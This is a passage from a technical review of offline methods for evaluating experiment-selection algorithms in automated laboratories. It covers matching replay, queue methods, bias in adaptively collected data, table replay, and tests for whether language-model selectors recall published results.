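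Two selectors can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap, because the same unknown yield may affect both. Suppose selectors P and Q can each run two experiments, and both run the untested condition $u$, whose yield lies between 60 and 80. P also runs a tested condition that yields 75, while Q runs one that yields 65.

| Yield of $u$ | Best yield with P | Best yield with Q |
|---|---|---|
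| 60% | 75% | 65% |
| 70% | 75% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |

P's range of 75 to 80 overlaps Q's range of 65 to 80, yet P is never worse than Q, whatever $u$ yields. An evaluator should therefore calculate the range of the difference between the selectors directly, using the same assumed yields for both. In longer campaigns, this means running both selectors on the same possible yield surfaces.

The evaluator can also report how steep the response would have to be to reverse a ranking. Suppose P is certain to reach 85, and Q's highest possible yield is at an untested condition 0.2 away from one that yields 70. Q can then overtake P only if $70+0.2L>85$, or $L>75$. A chemist may be able to judge whether the yield could change that steeply.

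If the difference could still have either sign, we can't rank the selectors from the log under that assumption, but the tree shows which experiments would help. Measuring the first untested condition would replace three branches with one, reducing the 243 histories to 81.

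## Replay that keeps only matching choices

An evaluator can also run the target selector and feed it results from the log. In matching replay, the evaluator steps through the log and keeps only the records where the target makes the same choice as the logger. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2011) analyses this method for websites that pick a news article for each visitor. Unlike the textbook estimators, matching replay was designed for selectors that keep learning.

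### The algorithm and why it is unbiased

The selector starts with an empty history. For each record in the log, the evaluator does the following:

1. Show the selector what the logger could see before choosing, such as the visitor's age or the substrate's structure, but not the logged choice or its result.
2. Ask the selector for its choice, given the history it has built up so far.
3. If the choice matches the logged one, reveal the result and add the record to the selector's history.
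4. If the choice differs, discard the record and leave the history as it was.

The replay ends after $T$ kept records, and the evaluator scores those.

Li and colleagues prove that this is unbiased if the records are independent and the logger picked each of $K$ options with equal probability. Take the simplest case, where every record concerns the same reaction, and write $h$ for the history kept so far. The next record contains choice $x$ and result $y$ with probability $\frac1K\,p(y\mid x)$, and the target agrees with it with probability $\pi_1(x\mid h)$. Among kept records, the probability of $x$ and $y$ is therefore

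$$\frac{\frac1K\,\pi_1(x\mid h)\,p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{x'}\frac1K\,\pi_1(x'\mid h)}=\pi_1(x\mid h)\,p(y\mid x),$$

because the target's probabilities sum to 1. This is also the probability that the target would choose $x$ and observe $y$ in live use. The same holds at every step, so the kept history has the same distribution as a live one.

Replay needs far less data than campaign weights do. A uniformly random logger with 100 conditions reproduces a given sequence of 20 choices only once in $10^{40}$ campaigns, but replay can assemble the sequence from records scattered through the log. Replay can do this because it assumes that an experiment gives the same average result wherever it occurs in the log.

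### The test on news recommendation

Li and colleagues checked the method against live results from the Yahoo! front page. For ten days in 2009, the site showed some visitors articles chosen at random from the roughly 20 available at any moment, which produced about 40 million records. Another group of visitors saw the article that the site's own program rated highest. Replaying that program's choices on the random records gave click rates very close to the live ones, for individual articles and for each day.

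That program's choices were fixed in advance for the replay, so the team also tested three selectors that learned from clicks. Unlogged business rules sometimes forced an article onto the page, which made the live results less clean. The team divided each replay estimate by the live click rate and checked whether this ratio moved together across selectors from day to day. The fitted slope between the simplest selector and one that grouped visitors by age and gender was 1.019 over 16 days. For a selector with a detailed model of each visitor, it was 1.113 over 18 days. A slope of 1 would be ideal, so replay seems good enough to detect large differences between learning selectors but might misjudge small ones.

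### The arithmetic for a campaign

If the logger in the running example had chosen uniformly at random from the 100 conditions, each record would match the target's choice with probability 1/100. Collecting the 20 matching steps of a full campaign would then take 2,000 logged experiments on average, and the laboratory would need about 2,800 to have a 95 per cent chance of collecting all 20. A log of 20 random experiments would contain 0.2 matching steps on average, and 82 per cent of such logs would contain none.

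Even 2,000 logged experiments yield only one simulated campaign, which may be a poor estimate of the selector's average performance. Li and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the first visitor determines which of two options a selector uses forever. One option always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. The selector's average reward is 0.5, but any single replay gives an average of 0 or 1, however long it runs. Averaging over 20 simulated campaigns would take about 40,000 logged experiments. With only 2,000, the laboratory could measure every condition 20 times and look up the results in a table, as the next section describes.

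Websites log enough events for replay to work even after discarding those that don't match. In *contextual*, a paper on software for comparing selectors, van Emden and Kaptein (2018) evaluated seven selectors on 45,811,883 logged events.

### What happens when the histories part

Real campaign logs are seldom random, which causes problems beyond wasted records. In an invented campaign with a budget of five experiments, both selectors begin by testing ligands 1 and 2 at 60 degrees. The logging selector then takes the better ligand and raises the temperature by 20 degrees at a time. The target selector tests ligand 3 at 60 degrees before raising the temperature for the best of the three.

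| Step | Logger's experiment | Yield | Target's choice in its own campaign | Target's choice given the logger's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ligand 1, 60° | 52% | Ligand 1, 60° | Ligand 1, 60° |
| 2 | Ligand 2, 60° | 64% | Ligand 2, 60° | Ligand 2, 60° |
| 3 | Ligand 2, 80° | 71% | Ligand 3, 60° | Ligand 3, 60° |
| 4 | Ligand 2, 100° | 78% | Ligand 2 or 3, 80° | Ligand 3, 60° |
| 5 | Ligand 2, 120° | 74% | Ligand 2 or 3, 100° | Ligand 3, 60° |

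Matching replay keeps the first two records. At step 3 the target selector chooses ligand 3 at 60 degrees, which nobody ran, so the replay ends after two of the five steps.

The missing yield also determines what the target does next. If ligand 3 gives less than 64 per cent, the target returns to ligand 2 and runs it at 80 and then 100 degrees. The log has both results, and the campaign would end at 78 per cent, as the logger's did. If ligand 3 gives more than 64 per cent, the target heats ligand 3 instead, and the log has no results for that ligand at any temperature. The final best yield could then be anything from just over 64 to 100 per cent. The evaluator can't tell which of these campaigns would have happened, because the logger never tried ligand 3.

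Replay can still continue if the target is given the logger's results at every step, as in the last column of the table. The target then agrees with the logger in two of five steps and appears to propose the same experiment three times in a row. In its own campaign it would run that experiment once and move on, and it might well end with an equally good result. The column shows what the target would choose next in someone else's campaign. Such proposals are useful (a later section suggests recording them during live work), but counting how often they match the logger's choices doesn't estimate $V(\pi_1)$. The count doesn't measure quality either, since a selector that improved on the logger would have to disagree with it somewhere.

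The refinements below all get more out of a log, but none of them can supply the yield of ligand 3.

### Rejection sampling with known propensities

If the logger was random but not uniform, keeping every match would fill the history with the logger's favourite choices. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2012), in *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*, use the recorded propensities to correct this. They keep a record with probability

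$$c\,\frac{\pi_1(x\mid h)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is the recorded propensity and the constant $c$ is small enough that the expression never exceeds 1.

In the earlier single-choice example, the logger picked B with probability 0.2 and the target would pick it with probability 0.7, so the largest allowed $c$ is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The evaluator then keeps every record of B but only about 11 per cent of the records of A. From 100 records, this leaves about 20 of B and 8.6 of A, which is the target's mix of 70 to 30.

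The logger may learn from its results, as long as the log records the probability of each choice when it was made. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) gives the overlap condition for this case. Any choice the target might make after some history must have had a positive propensity at every step of the log, whatever the logger had seen by then.

For a deterministic target and a single reaction, the evaluator can keep every match. The target chooses one particular experiment at each step, so discarding some of that experiment's results would only increase the number of logged experiments needed. With the slightly random logger from the section on weighting, whose smallest propensity was 0.001, twenty kept steps take at most 20,000 logged experiments on average, or 1,000 campaigns. That is far fewer than the millions that weighting needed for a single match, but still far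 too many for a laboratory with 100 conditions to choose from.

Dudík and colleagues also let the evaluator raise $c$ above the safe limit, which keeps more records at the price of some bias. An error at one step changes the history for all later steps, so the worst-case bias grows quickly with length. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of the target's probability that the rule fails to reproduce at any step, the total reward over $T$ steps can be wrong by up to

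$$\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 20 steps, this comes to 2.1 in the worst case, on a total that can't exceed 20. Dudík and colleagues argue that a slight bias is often worth accepting for a longer history.

### Storing results by experiment

Matching replay discards results for options that the target selector may choose a few steps later. Mandel, Liu and colleagues, in *The Queue Method*, avoid this by sorting all the logged results into one queue per option before the replay starts. Whenever the selector chooses an option, the evaluator removes a result from that option's queue and reveals it. The replay stops when the selector chooses an option whose queue is empty.

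The method doesn't need propensities, so it can be used when a person or even a deterministic logger made the choices. But it requires an option's results to be independent draws from one distribution. In the invented campaign, the target could use the logged results for ligand 2 at steps 4 and 5 if the evaluator knew that ligand 3 had failed, but the evaluator doesn't know this.

Mandel and colleagues compared the queues with rejection sampling on data from 4,396 students who played an educational game with ten possible settings. The queues lasted only slightly longer than rejection sampling for a selector that used Thompson sampling, but much longer for deterministic selectors.

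Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, extended the method to tasks where actions change a state, such as the age of a catalyst bed, which affects the yield. Each queue holds the results for one combination of state and action. They found little reason to prefer queues to rejection sampling in such tasks unless the propensities are unknown, because a replay can easily reach a state with few stored results. They also tried accepting or rejecting whole episodes, which doesn't require the evaluator to know the states. This worked well on short episodes but did much worse in a test with 20 steps, the length of the campaign in the running example.

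The queue method guarantees only that each result the evaluator reveals has the right distribution given the history so far. Some histories are more likely than others to reach an empty queue, so an average over the replays that finish can be biased. Suppose the target tests ligand A first, and noise makes the reading good half the time. After a good reading it heats A and ends with a yield of 90 per cent, and after a poor one it switches to ligand B and ends with 60, so its true average is 75. If the log has plenty of results for A and none for B, only the replays with a good first reading finish, and their average is 90.

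Restarting a replay after a queue runs empty doesn't help, because replays that need scarce results keep failing and the completed ones come mostly from the path with plenty of results. In their first paper, Mandel and colleagues suggest reporting only as many steps as nearly all replays reach, say 99 per cent. If yields lie between 0 and 100, the missing 1 per cent can shift the average by at most one point. In the running example, the log has one result for each of 20 conditions, so a target that starts with any of the other 80 has no steps to report.

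### Why the number of stored results matters

The 2016 paper assumes that a fixed sampling policy produced the log. A logging policy that learns repeats choices that worked and drops those that didn't, so the length of a queue depends on the results in it.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, give a small example. A logger tries options A and B once each, and each try either succeeds or fails. The third try goes to whichever did better, or to A if they tie. If the success rates are $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the average of A's logged results differs from $\mu_A$ on average by

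$$-\tfrac12\,\mu_A(1-\mu_A)\,\mu_B.$$

With both rates at 50 per cent, the average for A is about 44 per cent. This is because the selector tries A again after a lucky first result, which tends to pull its average back down, but after an unlucky one it may never try A again, leaving the low average uncorrected. Nie and colleagues prove that the bias is downward for a broad class of selectors that favour options with good results.

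In this example, if the log holds only one result for A, that result must be a failure, because A loses the third try only when it fails and B succeeds. If the log holds two results for A, their average success rate is 58 per cent. Mandel and colleagues shuffle each queue, which is harmless under a fixed sampling policy. Here, the first result drawn from A's shuffled queue would be a success only 44 per cent of the time. Keeping the results in their logged order brings the rate back to 50 per cent. But a target that needs A twice can finish only on logs with two results for A, and in those logs A's first try succeeded two times in three.

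Combining many campaigns in one queue reduces the problem, since campaigns with more results for A then contribute more of them, but a laboratory with only a handful of campaigns can't rely on this.

The bias can also be positive, so an evaluator can't simply adjust every average upwards. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that this can happen when the results also determine when the experiment stops and which option the analyst reports. If a chemist stops as soon as a condition passes her target, the average for that condition is likely to be too high. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, consider a company that tests a product until its average revenue passes a threshold or time runs out. The averages are too high overall, but those of the rejected products are too low. *Sharp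 Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) derives the leading term of the bias for stable algorithms and notes that such results have been largely unavailable for widely used algorithms.

If measurements are precise, the stored yields will be nearly right, but the gaps in the log will still depend on the results. In the invented campaign, the logger heated ligand 2 because it had yielded more than ligand 1 (64 versus 52). If ligand 1 had yielded more, the log would hold hot runs of ligand 1 instead, and a different set of targets could have completed a replay.

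### The shortened learning period

Matching replay also gives a learning selector less data than live use would. With $T$ records of random choices among $K$ options, it learns from only about $T/K$ of them. Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014), in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques*, compare this to running time $K$ times too fast. A simple selector that learns quickly can then score higher in replay than one with a better model that takes longer to fit, although the second would do better over the full period. They think this is the most likely reason a simple selector that ignored visitors' features won a public contest scored by replay on Yahoo! data.

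More records would solve the problem if conditions stayed the same, but news articles expire within a day or two. Nicol and colleagues therefore expand the existing log. They draw $K\times T$ records from it at random, with replacement, and replay the selector on them, which gives it about $T$ steps. They repeat this many times and average the results. Each record appears about $K$ times in an expanded log, so a selector could overfit to individual records. To make this less likely, they add a little random noise to the visitors' features.

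In a simulation with ten articles, the method's error fell much faster than plain replay's as the log grew. The method was also more accurate on about 630 short stretches of Yahoo! data, where plain replay tended to underestimate the click rate because the selector had too little time to learn. However, the estimate is no longer unbiased, and the main theorem covers a selector whose rule has stopped changing. Nicol and colleagues say that no guarantee holds in general while a selector is still learning, and in a 20-step campaign the selector is learning throughout.

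In the running example, the method would draw 2,000 records from the 20 in the log, so each would appear about 100 times. The target could then repeat a logged condition many times, but it would get the same reading every time, as if there were no measurement noise. The other 80 conditions would still be missing, and if a deterministic target chose one of them, the replay would skip every remaining record in the expanded log.

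## Replay against a table of completed experiments

Matching replay stops when the target selector chooses an experiment whose result is not in the log. This can't happen if the laboratory has measured every candidate. The evaluator can then simulate whole campaigns by looking up the result of each choice in a table. Adesiji and colleagues found that this method, table replay, is the most common way to benchmark self-driving labs.

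### Why a complete table needs no propensities

Write $Y(x)$ for the tabulated result of experiment $x$. Each step of the replay is then

$$x_{t+1}\sim\pi_1(\cdot\mid D_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=Y(x_{t+1}).$$

Replay against a complete table does not use the logging selector $\pi_0$. Weighting needs propensities because a log holds more results for candidates the logger was more likely to choose, and the evaluator has to correct for that. A complete table has a result for every candidate, so the order in which they were measured, and the reason for that order, make no difference. The target selector also builds up its own history during replay, so the evaluator doesn't have to work out what it would have chosen in another selector's campaign.

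The estimate is the average utility over $m$ replays, each with a new random seed:

$$\hat V(\pi_1)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}U\big(D_T^{(j)}\big).$$

Replays use only computing time, so the evaluator can run thousands and practically eliminate the error due to the selector's own randomness. Running more replays does not correct errors in the table.

In the running example, a complete table takes 100 experiments, the same number as five physical campaigns. Matching replay needed about 2,000 random experiments for one simulated campaign. The table for the reaction game of Shields and colleagues took 1,728 reactions and was used by 50 chemists and in 50 runs of the program. With up to 100 experiments each, those 100 campaigns could have taken 10,000 reactions in the laboratory.

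### Stable outcomes, order and noise

Table replay uses a past measurement in place of a new one, so the two must agree on average. Suppose a laboratory tested half of its solvents in spring with fresh catalyst and the other half in autumn with an old batch. The table then understates how well the autumn solvents perform in every replay, and a selector that favours them looks worse than it is.

An experiment's result must also not depend on which experiments came before it. In a reactor with an ageing catalyst bed, the table would need a separate entry for each condition at every age of the bed. Order can also affect how long the experiments take, even when it doesn't affect yield. A reactor may need an hour to cool from 120 to 60 degrees, but replay against a table of yields doesn't penalize a selector that keeps switching between the two.

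Noise is harder to handle. Most tables hold one reading per condition, so a selector that repeats an experiment to check a surprising result gets the same number back and seems to have confirmed it. Suppose ten conditions all truly yield 80 per cent and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten readings will be about 87.7 per cent on average. The same condition has that reading in every replay, whereas chance would favour different conditions in each live campaign, so a selector that tends to choose that condition can win all thousand runs.

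Repeated measurements help. With three readings per condition, the evaluator can show the selector one at random and score its final choice by the average of the other two. In the example, this score averages 80, the correct value. (The queue method in the previous section also uses repeated readings, but reveals each one only once.) Adding simulated noise to a single reading works less well, because the original error remains.

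A table also limits what a selector can choose. If it holds results at 60, 80 and 100 degrees and the best temperature is 88, replay can't reveal that a selector is good at fine-tuning. Adesiji and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of table replay, along with noise that becomes part of the table.

### Acceleration factor and enhancement factor

Published replays usually report one of the two ratios introduced in the first section. Let $n(y)$ be the number of experiments a selector needs to reach a result of at least $y$, and let $y^*(n)$ be its best result after $n$ experiments. Then

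$$\mathrm{AF}(y)=\frac{n_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{n_{\mathrm{sel}}(y)},\qquad \mathrm{EF}(n)=\frac{y^*_{\mathrm{sel}}(n)}{y^*_{\mathrm{ref}}(n)},$$

where "ref" is the reference strategy and "sel" the selector under test.

The usual reference is random search, whose progress follows from the distribution of outcomes in the table. Let $F(y)$ be the share of candidates with a result of at most $y$. All of $n$ independent random draws fall at or below $y$ with probability $F(y)^n$, so the median best result $y_n$ satisfies

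$$F(y_n)^n=\tfrac12.$$

After five draws, the best candidate found by random search is typically in the top 13 per cent, and after 20 draws it is typically in the top 3.4 per cent. A good selector therefore has less room to do better as the number of draws grows. In the studies that Adesiji and colleagues reviewed, the enhancement factor rose to a peak at about 10 to 20 experiments for each variable the selector controlled, and then declined.

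The acceleration factor depends on the chosen threshold. The review lists one physical study of 3D-printed structures twice, with a different threshold each time. The program reached the grid search's best toughness 18 times as fast as the grid search did. The factor was 56 when the threshold was instead the best toughness the program found within a time budget.

A different problem with the enhancement factor is that researchers use the name for two quantities. Some use it for the ratio of the two best results, which ranged from 1 to 2 in the review. Others use it for the ratio of the numbers of top candidates found, which reached 23. This difference in definition accounts for much of the spread mentioned in the first section.

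### Published results from complete tables

The review covers 42 studies with 63 benchmarks. The reported acceleration factors range from 1.3 to 100, with the median of 6 given earlier. A factor of 1.3 came from a simulated search over one variable, temperature, in which human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the program needed 10. Problems with more variables tended to give larger factors.

Of the 33 factors the review lists individually, 19 come from existing data and have a median of 5, while seven come from physical campaigns and have a median of 18. This difference doesn't mean that tables understate what selectors can do, because the physical studies dealt with other problems and four of the seven comparisons used a grid or a similar evenly spaced design as the reference. Laboratories may also be more likely to publish an expensive comparison if it came out well.

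The factor of 100 needs a closer look. It comes from a search for thin metal films in which a program needed 100 steps to match 10,000 random ones. The results came from a model fitted to experimental data, though, so many of those films may never have existed. (The next section covers the use of predictions as outcomes.)

Rohr, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking the Acceleration of Materials Discovery by Sequential Learning*, used only actual measurements. Each of their four tables gave the activity of 2,121 metal-oxide catalysts made from a different set of six elements. They compared several models with random search on three goals: finding any good catalyst, finding all the good ones, and predicting the activity of new ones. The best case was 20 times as fast as random search, but some models were poorly suited to a goal and made the search substantially slower than random.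 A laboratory can use such a table to identify a bad selector without running a physical campaign with it.

The choice of program makes a large difference even on similar problems. One group replayed three programs on toughness data for printed structures and found acceleration factors of 2, 4 and 8 over random search.

The reaction game is unusual because it compares the program with human chemists. The chemists led at first, by 15 per cent over the first five experiments according to Adesiji and colleagues, and the program then overtook them. All 100 campaigns used the same table, so differences between reagent batches or instruments cannot explain the result.

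### A replay of 28 wells

In the campaign by Liu and colleagues described earlier, an AI agent was measuring a plate of 28 wells when a researcher told it to measure every well. That instruction made the physical campaign useless for judging the agent's choices, but it produced a complete table. The team then replayed the plate with a simulated instrument, which returned the stored file for a well only after the agent selected that well. They ran 23 simulated campaigns with limits between 1 and 28 injections, usually three for each limit.

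The plate held six oxidant systems at four loadings each, and four controls. The best well contained the highest loading of potassium permanganate. No campaign with one or two injections identified it, but two of the three with four injections did, as did all 14 with eight or more. The agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order, which gives an acceleration factor of about 2.

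Liu and colleagues caution that random order is not a fair baseline for an informed strategy. For example, on this plate, a chemist who first tested each oxidant at its highest loading would have measured the best well within six injections. That schedule is easy to pick with hindsight, but starting at the highest loading is an ordinary choice.

The result also depends on the budget. In the single campaign with 28 injections, enough for every well, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best well only at its 21st injection. Its acceleration factor was 0.7, so it was slower than random selection. With that budget, the agent could find the best well whatever order it used. An unusually generous budget in replay may therefore produce behaviour that would not occur under the real budget.

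The best wells of three other oxidant systems gave only about 7 to 8 per cent of permanganate's signal. With a measurement uncertainty of about 13 per cent, permanganate's lead over the other oxidants is secure, but these three systems cannot be reliably ranked against each other. Every campaign with 12 or more injections still recovered the full ranking of all six systems, because each replay read the same stored files and so reproduced the same order whether or not it was real.

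### Tables left by earlier selectors

Complete tables are rare because a laboratory has to pay to test the poor conditions as well as the good ones. An ordinary log can serve as the table if the target may choose only among the logged experiments, since every choice then has a result. But the logging selector chose those experiments, and it usually favoured good candidates.

In the running example, five of the 100 conditions are good, and the log holds 20 conditions including four of the good ones. Suppose a random search goes through $N$ candidates without repeats, $K$ of them good. The good ones divide the other $N-K$ into $K+1$ stretches of equal average length, and the search must get through the first stretch before it meets a good one. The average number of draws is therefore

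$$\frac{N-K}{K+1}+1=\frac{N+1}{K+1}.$$

Random selection takes an average of 101/6 = 16.8 draws to find a good condition among all 100, but only 21/5 = 4.2 among the 20 in the log. A selector that needs three draws in both cases therefore has an acceleration factor of 5.6 on the full table and 1.4 on the log. Even a selector that always finds a good condition on its first draw would have a factor of only 4.2 on the log.

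Replay can also change the ranking of selectors, because they can lose different proportions of their draws. Suppose selector S begins with ten conditions in a solvent that never works, then finds a good condition on its second try elsewhere. The chemist who produced the log knew to avoid that solvent, so the log has no results for it. S would need twelve draws in the lab, but replay skips the first ten and counts only two. Selector T needs three draws in both cases, so replay ranks S above T even though T would find a good condition sooner in the lab.

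| Selector | Draws among all 100 | Acceleration factor | Draws among the 20 logged | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 16.8 | 1 | 4.2 | 1 |
| S | 12 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.1 |
| T | 3 | 5.6 | 3 | 1.4 |

T is four times as fast as S on the full table but slower than S on the log. The chemist knew which solvent to avoid, and S in effect benefits from that knowledge when it is replayed on the log.

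The loss of contrast appears in real data on the 3D-printed structures mentioned above. The full table covers an even grid of 600 designs. If the evaluator keeps only the designs that a Bayesian program runs before it has found all of the top 5 per cent, a later program tested on those designs has a smaller advantage over random search than on the full grid.

Replay on a log can also show that a new selector reaches a good result sooner, but not that it reaches a better result than the best in the log. If the logging selector's best yield was 93 per cent, no target selector can score above 93, even if it would have found the fifth good condition and that condition yields 97. With a budget of 20 and only 20 logged conditions to choose from, every selector that doesn't repeat a condition ends at exactly 93.

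### The AgentX replay

Yang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report a replay of this kind in *Advancing Model Research in AgentX*, which describes a system of AI agents that designs and tests changes to an online business's recommendation models. Each experiment's score is its AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The replay uses 473 recorded experiments in six environments, the largest with 348 and the smallest with three.

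Many of these experiments build on earlier ones. A "follow-up" refines a previous model, and a "composition" combines several. The replay preserves these dependencies, so a selector can choose a composition only after choosing all the experiments the composition combines. Without this rule, a selector could choose a finished combination as its first selection, which would be impossible in live research. Each selection reveals that experiment's recorded results and may make new candidates available.

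The team compared five selectors, with up to 20 selections per run and three runs each on the four larger environments. One selector picked at random, and a greedy one took the candidate whose parent experiment had scored highest. In the other three, a language-model agent picked the candidate. These three set the type of experiment by a fixed rotation, by a rule that adapted to the results (a "bandit"), or by leaving it to the agent. The first column of figures below covers the environment with 348 experiments. The second covers one with 21, where all the runs eventually found the same best model.

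| Selector | Average gain in AUC over the baseline after 20 selections | Average selections to reach the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0086 | 18.0 |
| Greedy | 0.0055 | 13.3 |
| Fixed rotation, agent picks | 0.0070 | 14.7 |
| Bandit, agent picks | 0.0088 | 16.7 |
| Agent decides both | 0.0063 | 10.7 |

The two selectors with the largest gains in the first environment were the two slowest in the second. Three runs are too few to draw a strong conclusion from this. The bandit's average gain depends heavily on one exceptional run, and the standard deviation across its three runs was 0.0051, more than the difference between any two selectors. Yang and colleagues conclude that no selector consistently led and that the fixed rotation remains an effective baseline.

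The enhancement factor would be misleading here. In the large environment, the agent that made every decision ended with an average AUC of 0.7800 and random choice with 0.7823, a ratio of 0.997. But the baseline model already scored 0.7737, and the agent's gain over that baseline was only 74 per cent of the gain from random choice.

The recorded experiments gave a selector few bad candidates to avoid. While the system was in production, 560 of 636 completed experiments had beaten their baselines. All 60 runs on the four larger environments reached the team's target of 0.001 above the baseline, 46 of them on their first selection. Yang and colleagues say the recorded options reflect earlier choices by people and agents, often extend promising paths, and include only branches that somebody ran.

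The lack of a clear winner therefore has two possible explanations. Elaborate selectors may be no better than simple ones at this kind of research, or the earlier selection may have left so little to get wrong that any selector would do well. The replay can't distinguish between them, though the second is hard to dismiss because random choice also did well. The candidates also came with finished code, which the agents could read before choosing. In live research, somebody would first have to think of the experiment and write the code, and the replay doesn't measure a selector's skill at either.

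The environment with 21 experiments has the budget problem described above, because 20 selections cover nearly all of them. Final scores there don't distinguish the selectors, so the only useful comparison is the number of selections needed. In the largest environment, the budget covered only 20 of 348 experiments. That environment contained 83 compositions, and none of the 15 runs selected one. In the agents' nine runs, no composition became available, because the agents never completed a full set of the required earlier experiments. A selector that deliberately worked towards a composition might have done better, but the runs included no example of one.

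Yang and colleagues also checked whether runs stopped improving because no better results were left in the table. They checked every run after five and after ten selections, for a total of 120 checks. In 110 of these, the run could still have reached a better recorded result within its remaining budget, and in 19 of those 110 it never improved again. This check requires access to the whole table. It distinguishes a selector that missed a better recorded result from one that had none left to find, but it cannot show whether experiments that nobody ran would have given better results.

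### Hindsight in the candidate list

Even a table with every cell filled can reveal part of the answer, because somebody chose which rows and columns to include. A chemist who has worked on a reaction for a year knows which ligands are worth including. If she uses that knowledge to draw up a table of 100 conditions, a selector tested on the table benefits from her year of work. Adesiji and colleagues note that benchmark campaigns often leave out the experiments used to set the limits of the search. An evaluator should ask when the table's conditions were chosen, and should prefer a table whose conditions the laboratory fixed before it had any results.

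A replay can also introduce hindsight by giving a selector feedback that it would not get in live use. Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Sets the Neutral MLIP-DFT Gap in Non-Covalent Binding*, built a table of binding-strength estimates from nine computational methods for 5,567 pairs of molecules. They used it to replay 40 rules for deciding which methods to run on each pair. Some rules learned from the results of all nine methods after every pair, although a live user would have seen only the results of the methods she ran. Ding and colleagues rightly say that such rules should be read as offline studies and not as strict simulations of live use.

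Their table also has empty cells, mostly where a calculation failed to converge. If a rule tries several methods, the replay uses the last one that gave a result. This is sensible, but the evaluator must still count the failed attempt against the selector. Otherwise the replay will overrate a selector that often picks unreliable methods.

The AgentX study contains a subtler case. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues examined whether written summaries of earlier experiments improved the agent's choices. The writers could not see the candidates' results, but the reviewers who corrected the summaries already knew how earlier benchmark runs on the same environments had turned out. The summaries brought no consistent improvement, so any leak probably did little harm, but if they had helped, it would have been difficult to say why.

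### Language models that may know the results

A selector trained on the literature may have memorized old results, in which case its score won't carry over to new tasks. In the running example, a language model that recalled a good condition on its first draw would have an acceleration factor of 16.8. That score also doesn't show how the model would have performed in the old campaign, because the results had not been published then. General chemical knowledge is different because the model would also bring it to a new reaction.

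Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular Déjà Vu*, looked for recall in the digits of a model's answers. A good chemist can estimate a molecule's solubility roughly from its structure, but generally can't get the third significant figure, which for experimental data is mostly within the measurement noise. The team therefore took the answers with a correct first figure and counted how many also had the correct second figure, and did the same for the third. Someone guessing from only the distribution of values in the dataset would get the next figure right about one time in ten, or somewhat more often where the digits cluster.

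They tested 22 models on 12 datasets and found significant recall in 89 of the 264 combinations. With the models' reasoning set to a minimum, the number fell to 47. Recall was concentrated in a few datasets, including ESOL (solubilities) and FreeSolv (energies of molecules dissolving in water). On FreeSolv, one model had a median error of 0.02 kilocalories per mole. A prediction can hardly be that accurate, because most of the published values have an assumed uncertainty of 0.6. Older models showed less recall than current ones.

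Disguising the molecules helped only partly. Busch and colleagues tested four models on the three datasets with the most recall, after removing the names and encoding the structures with substitute characters. They still found recall in a quarter of the model-dataset combinations. Errors also rose, but the team points out that the disguise hides useful chemistry as well as the molecule's identity. Blinding a selector this way may therefore penalize it for losing knowledge it could properly use.

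Replay can also test whether a selector uses the results at all. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) replayed language-model selectors on five tables of gene experiments, each with more than 18,000 genes. The selector chose 128 genes in each of five rounds and tried to find those with a strong effect. In a second version, the team shuffled the results so that the selector received some other gene's outcome for each gene it chose. A selector that learns from its experiments should do much worse with shuffled results.

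With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, shuffling the results made no clear difference. On one table the selector found an average of 59.4 of the 654 strong genes with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. On another it found 51.8 and 57.6, respectively. A random choice of 640 genes would have found at most about 23 on the first table, so the selector clearly used relevant information, but the model had that information before the campaign began. The test can't show whether it was general biology or recall of the published experiments. Gupta and colleagues also ran replays on ESOL and FreeSolv, two of the datasets for which Busch and colleagues later found the most recall.

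These results concern older models and one way of prompting them, so they don't show that current language models ignore feedback. *FGSS-BO* (2026) reports a similar test on a newer optimizer that combines a language model with a statistical model. The test shuffled the results in only one part of the system, and the rest could still use the true results. With true feedback, the final result was better by 0.028 on average, but a measure of progress over the whole search was worse by 0.035. The 95 per cent intervals for both differences include zero. With six pairs of runs and most of the true results still in use, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

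The shuffling test takes little effort, and an evaluator should run it whenever a language model does well in table replay. If the score stays the same, the replay has measured what the model learned about that table in training, and a laboratory can't expect the same performance on a reaction missing from the training data. If the score drops, the selector does use the results of its experiments, although it may also have memorized some of the table.

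Newer tables reduce the risk of recall. *RxnOptBench* (2026) draws on 552 tables of reaction conditions from papers first published in 2025. It does not claim to be free of contamination, because developers do not always disclose when their training data end. A laboratory's own unpublished table is safer, if nobody has uploaded it to the service that runs the model.

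## Predicting the outcomes the log does not contain

A laboratory whose table is incomplete can fill the empty cells with predictions. It fits an outcome model, which predicts the result of any experiment from the logged ones, and runs the target selector against the model instead of the real reaction. The search for thin metal films in the previous section, with its acceleration factor of 100, used predicted outcomes. Unlike replay, an outcome model always returns a number, even for conditions the log barely covers.

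### Simulating a campaign

After fitting the model, the evaluator simulates a campaign as follows:

1. Give the target selector an empty history and ask for its first choice.
2. Use the model to generate a result for that choice.
3. Add the choice and the simulated result to the history, and ask for the next choice.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then compute the utility.

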